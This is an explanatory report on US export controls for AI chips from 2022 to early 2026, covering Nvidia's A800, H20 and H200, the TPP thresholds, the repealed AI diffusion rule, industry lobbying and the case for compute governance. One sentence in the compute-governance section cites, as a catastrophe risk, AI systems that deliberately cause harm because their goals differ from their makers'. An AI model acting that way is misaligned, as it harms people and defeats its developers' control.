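# Chipmaker opposition to AI export controls and chip location verification

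## Before 2025: AI chips, export controls and the case for governing computing power

Advanced AI models run on specialised processors that a handful of companies design and make, and the United States limits where those companies may sell them. From January 2025 Nvidia, the largest designer of these chips, fought new American restrictions alongside other semiconductor firms and their trade association. They also opposed proposals for location verification, which is any method of checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. Some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, backed tighter controls. By autumn 2025 the dispute had reached the annual US defence bill. The dispute matters for AI safety as well as trade because several proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe depend on governments knowing who holds large numbers of chips.

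### AI chips and the companies that make them

An AI chip is a processor built to train and run AI models, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) or a similar accelerator. Engineers first developed GPUs to draw computer graphics, and AI researchers adopted them for training between about 2010 and 2012. Current AI models are neural networks, which contain very many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer passes examples through the network and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the output. Most of this work is multiplying two numbers and adding a third, and an AI chip does a great many of these calculations at once.

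No single chip is fast enough to train a frontier model. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers to notify the government of any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip for data centres, performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so one H100 would need about 3,200 years to reach that total. A cluster of 20,000 would need 58 days at that theoretical peak speed, which real training runs do not sustain. The chips in such a cluster have to exchange intermediate results throughout training, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip.

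*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computing power behind notable AI models had doubled about every six months since 2010. The computing power a given sum could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference by buying more chips. Amazon had by then announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which would draw over 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Running finished models for customers (inference) takes more computing power in total than training, though a single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips.

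Very few firms can supply this hardware. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, according to figures collected by Sastry and colleagues; its competitors include AMD and Intel. Nvidia does not manufacture its own chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips, and it relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a newcomer cannot quickly add supply. Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that market outside China.

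### How an export licence works

An export control is a rule that forbids sending a product to certain places or buyers, or requires a government licence to do so. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on AI chips. Each entry on its list of controlled goods gives technical thresholds and the destinations where they apply. Before shipping a chip, a company compares the chip's specifications with the entry, then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If it needs a licence, it applies to BIS, which consults other government departments.

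The outcome of a licence application depends heavily on the review policy for the destination. Under a "presumption of approval", officials grant the licence unless they find a reason against it, while under a "presumption of denial" they refuse it by default. Licence exceptions let a company ship without an individual licence if it meets set conditions. Because factories in Taiwan make most of the chips, BIS also uses "foreign direct product" rules, which extend American jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software.

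### The 2022 controls and the A800

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to customers in China. General rules followed on 7 October, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for shipping advanced AI chips to China and set a presumption of denial for most licence applications. The bureau gave military reasons, including nuclear weapons design, missile development and battlefield planning, and also cited the Chinese state's use of AI for surveillance.

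The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. The chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and its processing speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations had to be 4,800 or more. A designer could therefore sell a chip in China without a licence by keeping either figure below its threshold.

Nvidia responded with the A800, a chip with a lower link speed. Within five weeks, Chinese computer sellers were advertising it, according to *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022). The A800 exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA introduces new product line for China adhering to US export regulations*. Nvidia told reporters that the chip met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", the South China Morning Post reported.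 The company later offered the H800, a counterpart to the H100 that also had a reduced link speed. Both chips were legal, but they left Chinese buyers with most of what the rule was supposed to withhold. BIS concluded a year later that certain chips outside the rule could train AI models nearly as well as the chips it covered.

### Total processing performance and the 2023 controls

BIS rewrote the thresholds in October 2023. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it dropped the link-speed test and defined a single measure of computing speed, total processing performance (TPP):

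TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add calculations, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because the industry usually counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" normally equals the speed on the datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length puts the different formats on one scale. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's formats give different results, the highest one is used.

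Under the technical notes, BIS counts only a chip's "dense" speed when calculating TPP. Many AI chips run faster on "sparse" data, in which a fixed share of the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip, and manufacturers often advertise that faster speed. Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with an asterisk. Lockwood's technical reference page gives the dense speed as 1,978.9 trillion, so the H100's TPP is 1,978.9 × 8, or about 15,830. The 16-bit figures give the same result (989.4 × 16). Multiplying the advertised speed by 8 would give nearly 31,700, twice the correct TPP.

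Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. The chip runs at 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. Both figures give a TPP of 2,368.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense speed at 8 bits (trillion operations a second) | 1,978.9 | 296 |
| Dense speed at 16 bits (trillion operations a second) | 989.4 | 148 |
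| TPP | about 15,830 | 2,368 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |

By this measure, the H100 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20. However, TPP does not account for memory, where the H20 is better. Nvidia's later H200 combines the H100's processor with more and faster memory, so the H200 and H100 have the same TPP.

The 2023 rule joined TPP to a second quantity, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. BIS added it to stop buyers from assembling many small chips into the equivalent of a few forbidden ones. For data-centre chips the two quantities define two tiers:

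- The upper tier covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. These need a licence.
- The lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. A company could ship these to China under a licence exception if it notified BIS beforehand and the agency, after a 25-day review, raised no objection.

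The H20's odd specification follows from these limits. Nvidia gave it a TPP of 2,368, just 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. At 2,368, a chip falls outside both tiers if its density is below 3.2, which requires an area of more than 740 square millimetres. At 2,400, the permitted density halves, and the chip would have to be larger than 1,500 square millimetres. A designer can also meet a density limit by disabling part of a large chip, which lowers the TPP without changing the area. Because the rules no longer limited link speed, the H20 could exchange data at 900 gigabytes a second, more than twice the rate of the A800.

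BIS also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, because it had learned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres outside China. Nvidia said in a securities filing that these countries included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and that the products now covered included the A800 and H800. BIS set a presumption of approval for most of the added countries, but a company headquartered in China faced a presumption of denial wherever it took delivery. The licensing rules still didn't cover renting chips over the internet; BIS only asked cloud companies for comments on how it might regulate that.

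The second round hurt Nvidia's China business far more than the first. Fortune (2024) reported that in February 2024 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had not granted the company a single licence to ship restricted products to China. Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* attributed a significant fall in data-centre sales to China to the licensing requirements. Kress expected China to supply a mid-single-digit percentage of data-centre revenue in the next quarter. The fall had little effect on the company as a whole, whose profit for the year rose 581% to $29.8 billion, according to South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, said that Nvidia would do its best to compete in China within the American specifications.

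The industry's main objections date from this period. When BIS invited comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it was also concerned about controls imposed by only one country. Other commenters complained about the rule's complexity and the lack of consultation beforehand. BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

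### The argument for governing computing power

Export controls are one form of compute governance, which means using control over, or knowledge of, computing power to govern how people develop AI. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from institutions including OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, argued for it at length in February 2024. They start from the three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power. Once someone publishes data or an algorithm, anybody can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues attribute four useful properties to them.

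Large clusters of AI chips are *detectable*. A frontier cluster fills an industrial building, draws as much power as tens of thousands of homes and needs permits. Satellite images can show the building, but they cannot reliably show whether it holds AI chips or ordinary servers, and a determined government could build underground. A crate of chips in transit has none of these signs, so smuggling is harder to detect.

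AI chips are *excludable*: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two users cannot have the same computing power at the same time. This control passes to the buyer when the chip is sold. A government can refuse an export licence, but after a lawful export it depends on the buyer not to resell the chip or rent it to someone the rules were meant to exclude. Proposals for location verification address part of this problem.

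Chips are *quantifiable* because officials can count them and measure their operations per second, whereas nobody has a comparable unit for scientific talent. TPP is one such measure, and the AI diffusion rule of January 2025 used it as the unit for national quotas. The A800 suggests that choosing what to measure is harder than measuring it. BIS could easily measure link speed in 2022, but Nvidia could reduce it without giving up much of what customers wanted.

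The *supply of AI chips is also concentrated*, so a rule that binds Nvidia, TSMC and ASML reaches nearly the whole market. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this is the most likely of the four properties to change.

The paper argues that these properties would let a government do three things. The government could see who is building advanced AI, for instance through reports from cloud companies or an international chip registry. It could influence who gets computing power. It could also enforce rules, perhaps by limiting how many chips can be networked together, disabling chips remotely, or requiring several parties to consent before a risky training run. The paper presents these as possibilities, and its authors disagree about which would be desirable.

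Sastry and colleagues argue that if governments regulate only harmful uses of AI, as they do with most products, they may act too late. A finished model runs on few chips, thieves can copy it, and a dangerous one could do damage inside the company that built it before any customer had access. Training is the stage that requires thousands of chips.

That reply depends on the link between a model's danger and its scale, and the paper describes several ways the link could weaken. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Some narrow models may be dangerous at small scale; the 2023 executive order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers might learn to spread training across many sites. Governing computing power also carries political risks, including threats to privacy and a concentration of power in whoever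 controls the chips. For these reasons, the paper recommends leaving small-scale computing alone. Most of the proposals were untested in 2024.

### Two different aims

People who favour controls on chips may have either of two aims. One is to hold back a rival state, China, by denying it the computing power for advanced weapons, surveillance and military planning. BIS gave this justification for both of its rules. The other is to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI, whoever builds it. Sastry and colleagues list biological weapons among the risks, along with AI systems that deliberately cause harm because their goals differ from their makers' goals, and they mention human extinction as a possible result.

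A measure can serve one aim much better than the other. Keeping every advanced chip in American data centres would hold back China as much as chip controls can, but an American company could still train a dangerous model on those chips. A limit on the size of training runs that applied to every developer worldwide would reduce the risk of catastrophe without giving any country an advantage. Knowing where chips are serves both aims. A lead over China could also serve both if it gave the leading country room to be careful, but this assumes that the country would use it that way.

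Export controls can also make computing power harder to govern, because they give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, and governing through either of two independent chains would be harder. Critics of the 2022 rule pointed to the relatively advanced 7-nanometre chip that appeared in Huawei phones in 2023 as a sign that the rule was already pushing China towards independence. Defenders answered that China had been working towards it long before October 2022.

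## January to May 2025: the AI diffusion rule and its repeal

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Trump returned to office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its chip controls from China and several dozen other countries to the whole world. The AI diffusion rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), set quotas of computing power for most countries and put export controls on trained AI models for the first time. Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so most of it never took practical effect.

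BIS had designed its earlier controls to keep even small numbers of chips from Chinese military and intelligence services, while the new rule dealt with large numbers of chips elsewhere. Chinese companies had been buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and BIS expected American developers to build large clusters abroad, where the risk of theft was higher. Officials listed weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance among the dangers of advanced models. They also argued that slowing the spread of the largest clusters would leave time to study the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards. This reasoning covered both holding back China and preventing an AI catastrophe, but the rule did not limit what American companies could train at home.

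### A worldwide licence requirement and three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to send any chip in the upper tier of the 2023 controls, such as the H100, to any country. BIS then eased the requirement for some buyers, depending on where they were located and headquartered.

BIS named 18 allied countries that kept nearly unrestricted access to the chips. Ten are in the European Union: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other eight are the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A buyer in one of these countries needed no licence if its parent company was also from the group or from the United States, but it had to certify that it would not pass the chips to outsiders.

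*Embargoed countries* are those under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS kept its presumption of denial for these countries and for Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

*Capped countries* were all the rest, including Poland, Portugal, India, Israel and Brazil. BIS intended to approve applications for these countries up to a fixed total of computing power and refuse any beyond it.

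### The country cap and the small-order exception in H100s

The cap was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per country for the three years from 2025 to 2027 together. At 15,831 TPP per H100:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The Biden White House rounded this figure to 50,000 advanced GPUs in a fact sheet. A government could double its cap by signing an arrangement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security.

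Small orders needed no licence and did not count against the cap. A single buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive 26.9 million TPP a year:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 1,699 H100s

The buyer had to certify that its total purchases from all sellers were within the limit, and the seller had to send the certificate to BIS. The exception did not cover sales through distributors.

BIS said that small orders provided far too little computing power to train the most advanced models. Even at theoretical peak speed, 1,699 H100s would need almost two years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order. But if one company gathered a country's whole cap of 49,900 H100s in a single cluster, it could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days at peak speed. BIS described the cap as enough for any model short of the frontier. That would be true only if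 frontier developers kept moving to larger clusters.

### Approved data-centre operators

A company that wanted more chips in a capped country could apply to become an approved data-centre operator, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls a validated end user. Chips sold to approved operators did not count against the country's cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

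Companies from the United States and the allied countries could seek *universal* approval, which let them build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. Holders could place at most 25% of their AI computing power outside the United States and the allied countries, and at most 7% in any one capped country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore hold up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 in capped countries and no more than 70,000 in a single capped country such as India.

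*National* approval was also open to companies from capped countries, and each approval covered one company in one country. The quota was to rise each quarter, from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. BIS set these figures to stay about twelve months behind the computing clusters it thought the most advanced models would need.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
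|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | One buyer, each year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence | All other buyers in a capped country together, 2025–2027 | 790 million | about 49,900 |
| National approval | One company in one country | 633 million, rising to 5,064 million | about 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal approval | A company from the US or an allied country | 7% of its total per capped country, 25% in all of them | depends on the company's size |

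AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), which reproduces the legal text, lists the demanding conditions that came with approval. Operators had to meet FedRAMP High, the American government's strictest cloud security standard, and build server rooms without windows. They also had to keep guards on patrol around the clock or install an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Twice a year, they had to report to BIS how many chips they held and where. They also had to remove advanced Chinese chips from their supply chains.

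One condition was an early official form of location verification. Applicants for national approval had to explain how they would confirm that chips had not left the country, and BIS suggested measuring "ping times to nearby secure servers". A ping time is how long a message takes to reach another computer and return, which sets a maximum distance between the two.

The rule also restricted some remote access, which means renting computing power on chips held in another country. BIS had left this gap open in 2023. Approved operators could not rent chips to a company from outside the United States and the allied countries to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold, and buyers in allied countries had to promise not to do so either. Renting chips to run finished models remained legal.

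### Model weights

BIS required a licence to export the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it presumed denial for recipients from outside the United States and the allied countries. Weights are easier to divert than chips because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere at once. Someone who holds the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that developers build into their products.

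BIS exempted open weights, meaning weights that a developer has published, because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal it. The practical threshold would therefore have risen whenever someone published a stronger model. A developer could still serve foreign customers over the internet without giving them the weights.

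BIS also claimed authority over models trained abroad on chips that its rules covered. A company in a capped country that trained a frontier model on American hardware would have needed a licence to send the weights to another country, unless it published the weights.

### Gaming computers and the reach of the rule

In a statement on 13 January, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule a "sweeping overreach" that would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs".

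The claim about gaming hardware is partly right. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for games, has a TPP of 5,285, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D*. That is above the upper tier's threshold of 4,800, so the worldwide licence requirement applied to the card. But Finkle's statement did not mention an exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres. The 2023 rules already included this exception, and the diffusion rule extended it from certain countries to every country without an arms embargo. A shop in Warsaw could have kept importing RTX 4090s without a licence. The exception did not cover Chinese-owned buyers, so sellers would still have had to check who owned their customers.

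Finkle also said the rule would put officials in control of how companies design and market chips. The rule did not specify how Nvidia had to design its chips. Export thresholds do influence design (Nvidia built the H20 to fall just below one), but they already did in 2022.

The broader complaint that the rule overreached is stronger. BIS said the rule addressed "only the starkest risks" and left most AI technology alone. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members earn more than 99% of the American industry's revenue, called this "simply incorrect" in a submission on 15 April. It pointed out that the licence requirement covered older and slower chips, regardless of their use or the size of the cluster. The White House answered that the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell under the small-order limit. It gave no figures, and the number of orders says little about the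 number of chips, because a few cloud companies buy in huge quantities. A university would have had little trouble with the rule, but the largest customers of Nvidia and its competitors would have needed approval for much of what they planned to build abroad.

### The complaint about secrecy

Nvidia said officials had drafted the rule "in secret and without proper legislative review". Six trade groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association and SEMI, which represents the companies that supply chip factories, wrote to President Biden the same day in NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025). They objected that BIS had neither published a draft for comment nor consulted industry, and asked Biden to stop issuing such rules in the last days of his presidency. John Neuffer, the Semiconductor Industry Association's president, said in *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing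 New Export Controls* (2025) that the government was rushing out a major policy shift "without any meaningful input from industry".

The White House replied that the rule followed ten months of engagement with members of Congress, foreign allies and industry representatives, among others. BIS's account of how it prepared the rule mentions the Defense, Energy and State Departments, the intelligence agencies and unnamed technical experts, but no companies. The law did not require public consultation, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS issue export rules without publishing a draft first. BIS relied on that exemption.

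However, industry knew about the plan before publication. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president of the cloud company Oracle, attacked it by name on 19 December 2024, and the trade groups wrote that they had learned of it that month. They also complained of rules that demanded immediate compliance, but the diffusion rule gave companies four months to comply, and a year to meet the main security standards. The groups were right that BIS reorganised a worldwide market without first showing the public a draft. The bureau accepted comments only after publication, when changing the quotas would require amending the rule.

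### The objections to the caps

The association made its most specific arguments against the quotas in its April submission. Every capped country received the same quota of 790 million TPP, so Luxembourg could buy as much as India. BIS never explained why the cap should ignore population or demand. A uniform cap makes sense only for keeping any one country from assembling a frontier cluster, since the number of chips needed for that does not depend on the country's population.

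The association also found it inexplicable that BIS had capped "more than twenty NATO allies". The correct number is 19, since of NATO's 32 members, only the United States and 12 countries in the allied group had no caps. The criticism is still fair, because BIS did not explain how Poland or Portugal had failed its two tests for the allied group. The tests were that a government had measures against diversion (moving a legally sold chip to a forbidden buyer or country) and that local companies were likely to use advanced AI in the common interest. The rule also divided the European Union, with 10 members in the allied group and 17 under caps. European officials worried about access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

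Another warning was that one large cloud company could use up a country's entire cap and shut out its competitors. This could happen only while the company lacked approval, because chips for approved operators did not count toward the cap. But the approval system also favored large companies, because its percentage limits allowed them more chips. The association described it as a design for a "global oligopoly". For an American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s, 7% was 70,000 chips per country. A neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, might own 20,000. Its 7% would be 1,400 chips, fewer than anyone could buy under the small-order exception. The security conditions would also have cost a small company proportionally more. Defenders could answer that a few large, closely inspected operators are easier to supervise than hundreds of small ones, but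 they would be conceding that the rule hurt competition.

The association was also right that the fixed limits would become more restrictive over time. Some of its members had nearly quadrupled the TPP of their products in two years, so about 425 of the newer chips could exhaust a small-order limit that allowed 1,699 H100s. Those 425 chips would do as much computing, so the buyer would lose nothing at first, but the limit would become a problem as ordinary customers needed more computing power each year. BIS had let the quotas for nationally approved companies grow eightfold by 2027 but kept the small-order limit and the country cap flat, and promised only to review later allocations every year.

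Another objection was that chips would count against the caps repeatedly as unfinished wafers moved between factories in different countries. BIS had largely dealt with this through a separate exception for manufacturing shipments to private firms, which it said did not count against the caps. The association replied that the exception left out repair and refurbishment.

### Lost markets and security gains

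Chipmakers and cloud companies agreed most on the objection that foreign customers would turn to China. Glueck (2024), in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, said the plan guaranteed that the United States would cede most of the world's advanced AI projects to China. Glueck ranked it below the Clipper Chip, a government encryption device of the 1990s, as the worst government technology idea in history. Two weeks later Glueck (2025), in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, predicted that the plan would be among the most destructive regulations ever to hit the American technology industry. Oracle, which rents out AI chips, had a direct interest in the limits on cloud companies.

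The White House wrote that the world's AI should run "on American rails", the same outcome that Oracle said the rule would throw away. It estimated that a universally approved company could place hundreds of thousands of chips in countries whose chip imports were capped. The rule also banned advanced Chinese chips from approved data centres, which would have pushed operators towards American suppliers.

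Which side was right depends on whether Chinese companies could have supplied what the caps withheld. As evidence of competition, the Semiconductor Industry Association cited press reports about Alibaba's overseas cloud services and a Huawei data centre in Egypt. These reports show that Chinese cloud companies wanted foreign customers, but not that China could export tens of thousands of competitive AI chips to a country that had reached its cap. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, described a slower danger, in which capped countries would reduce their dependence on the United States because they had learned that it might cut them off. CSIS also noted that the exemption for open weights gave those countries a reason to favour open models, a field in which China was promoting itself. Neither forecast was tested, because BIS dropped the rule before the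 caps took effect.

Nvidia's remaining claim, that the rule would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security", was too strong. Before 2025, a company in Poland with no Chinese parent could buy any number of H100s without a licence, and BIS had no routine way of learning where they went. The rule would have made large purchases visible to the bureau and required approved operators to account for their chips. It would also have outlawed some exports of frontier model weights that had previously required no licence.

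The rule's weak point was the small-order exception, which relied on the buyer's own declaration. A smuggler with several front companies could have claimed the exception for 1,699 H100s a year through each one. BIS would have received notice of single shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. But the Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that the bureau had the staff to investigate those notices while the government was cutting jobs.

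### The repeal

Two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the bureau said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, who led the bureau, told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. BIS promised a formal notice of repeal and, later, a replacement.

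The diplomatic reason is the easiest to support from the rule itself, which placed 19 NATO members under caps. The claim about innovation was a forecast, and BIS published no estimate of the harm. BIS also did not explain in the announcement how the government would now prevent a frontier-scale cluster from being built in a country with weak safeguards, which had worried the previous administration.

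It is harder to establish whether lobbying caused the repeal, though the industry certainly tried to bring it about. In January, Nvidia issued a statement praising the first Trump administration and looking forward to a return to its policies. Glueck (2025) renewed Oracle's attack in *America Last*, two weeks into the new presidency. The Semiconductor Industry Association filed its comments a month early to give the administration time to act on them. BIS then gave reasons for the repeal that closely matched the industry's.

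The resemblance is weaker evidence than it appears, because the administration could have influenced the industry instead. The association's complaint about "unnecessarily burdensome" requirements quoted a White House fact sheet of 23 January. The new administration also had its own motives. Kessler presented the decision as a rejection of Biden's AI policies in general. Law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* suggested that new restrictions could give the United States leverage in trade negotiations with individual countries, which a uniform quota would not.

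The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) recorded 67 formal comments, but they probably mattered little because it announced the repeal before the comment deadline. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Urges Raimondo to Close Dangerous Loopholes in New Export Control Rules* (2024), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, made a more direct accusation about a different rule. He questioned the semiconductor industry's "undue influence" over controls that the bureau had issued on 2 December 2024. The evidence that companies influenced the repeal of the diffusion rule is circumstantial. They asked for it, and a government already inclined to repeal the rule did so.

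### Guidance in place of quotas

On the day of the repeal, BIS issued three guidance documents, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). In one, BIS warned companies that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, could break American export law. In another, on American chips that train or run AI models for Chinese companies, it relied on existing "catch-all" controls. Under these controls, an exporter may need a licence for an otherwise unrestricted sale if it knows that the buyer intends a forbidden use. In the third, BIS advised companies on how to recognise diversion.

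This moved much of the work from the government to the sellers. Under the diffusion rule, BIS would have examined a large order before the chips shipped. Under the guidance, a company had to investigate its customer and decide for itself whether to apply for a licence. Morrison Foerster told clients in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that they now had more checks to perform, even as the repeal opened the way to AI projects in countries that the rule would have limited. The guidance set no quotas and did not require anyone to report where chips were.

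The administration later added the American AI Exports Program, which SEMI (2025) described as a way to connect American companies with foreign buyers and give government backing to groups of firms that sell together.

More than a year after announcing the repeal of the diffusion rule, BIS had apparently not formally completed it, and companies were relying on Kessler's instruction not to enforce the rule. On 26 August 2026 CustomsMobile, a website that reprints trade regulations, still showed the rule's requirement to attach a purchase order to licence applications for AI chips. Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 740*, another reprint, still lists the rule's exceptions for allied countries, manufacturing and small orders.

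## April 2025 to early 2026: the H20 and H200 decisions and the argument for selling to China

While BIS was preparing to repeal the diffusion rule, the Trump administration tightened controls on China. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2023 thresholds. Over the next nine months the administration reversed its decision, asked for a share of the revenue, and then opened the way to sales of the much faster H200. Nvidia argued throughout that selling to China served American interests because it kept Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

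### The H20 licence requirement

Chinese demand for the H20 was rising when the order came, as Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance bought more of the chips to run low-cost models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Nellis reported for Reuters. American officials told Nvidia that the H20 might be used in a Chinese supercomputer or diverted to one, according to Mobile World Live's *Nvidia to write off $5.5B as US expands chip curbs*. On 14 April they told the company that the requirement would last indefinitely. They also restricted AMD's MI308, a similar chip, TrendForce noted.

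BIS can tell a company directly that a product needs a licence, so it did not have to rewrite its thresholds. Nvidia said in its filing that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, neither of which is included in total processing performance (TPP).

Nvidia at first expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments. Nvidia (2025) reported in May that the final charge for the quarter was $4.5 billion. The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Without the requirement, the H20 would have made up about 15% of the quarter's revenue. Nvidia expected to lose another $8 billion in sales the following quarter. It was unlikely to sell the stock elsewhere because customers outside China could buy much faster chips.

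Jensen Huang had already raised the matter with President Trump. According to Data Center Dynamics' *US govt imposes restrictions on Nvidia H20s*, press reports that week said the administration had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Nvidia also announced plans to build up to $500 billion of AI servers in the United States. The administration still imposed the licence requirement.

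### The July reversal and the 15% share

Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the change as a way to keep Chinese developers using American technology, and linked it to trade talks over Chinese rare-earth magnets.

In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and MI308 in China. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application. The payment also did not address the original reason for the restriction, which was to keep the chips out of supercomputers. An official could consistently support the sales by arguing that the H20 was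 too slow to matter, but that would imply that the April order had been a mistake.

The arrangement raised almost no money for the US government. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia told investors that the chip brought in about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, so the government's 15% share could not have exceeded about $7.5 million. The company described its data-centre chip sales to China in that quarter as essentially nil, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025).

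### The H200 decision and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025, after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, according to law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). The US government would take a 25% cut.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on 15 January with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits. AMD's MI325X, which BIS also named, has a TPP of about 20,900, so the agency seems to have set the TPP limit to admit it.

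To qualify for the easier review, an exporter had to certify several things:

- Sales to China would not delay any American customer's order, or take factory capacity away from chips of the same or a more advanced kind meant for American users.
- The total TPP of a given chip model exported to China would be no more than half of what American customers had received since the model's launch.
- The buyer was not a military or otherwise forbidden user, and would screen anyone who rented the chips remotely.
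- An independent American laboratory would test a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' specifications.

The volume limit was generous. If American customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could have applied to send 500,000 to China, about ten times the diffusion rule's three-year cap for a country such as Poland. BIS could still refuse any application, but it set no fixed ceiling.

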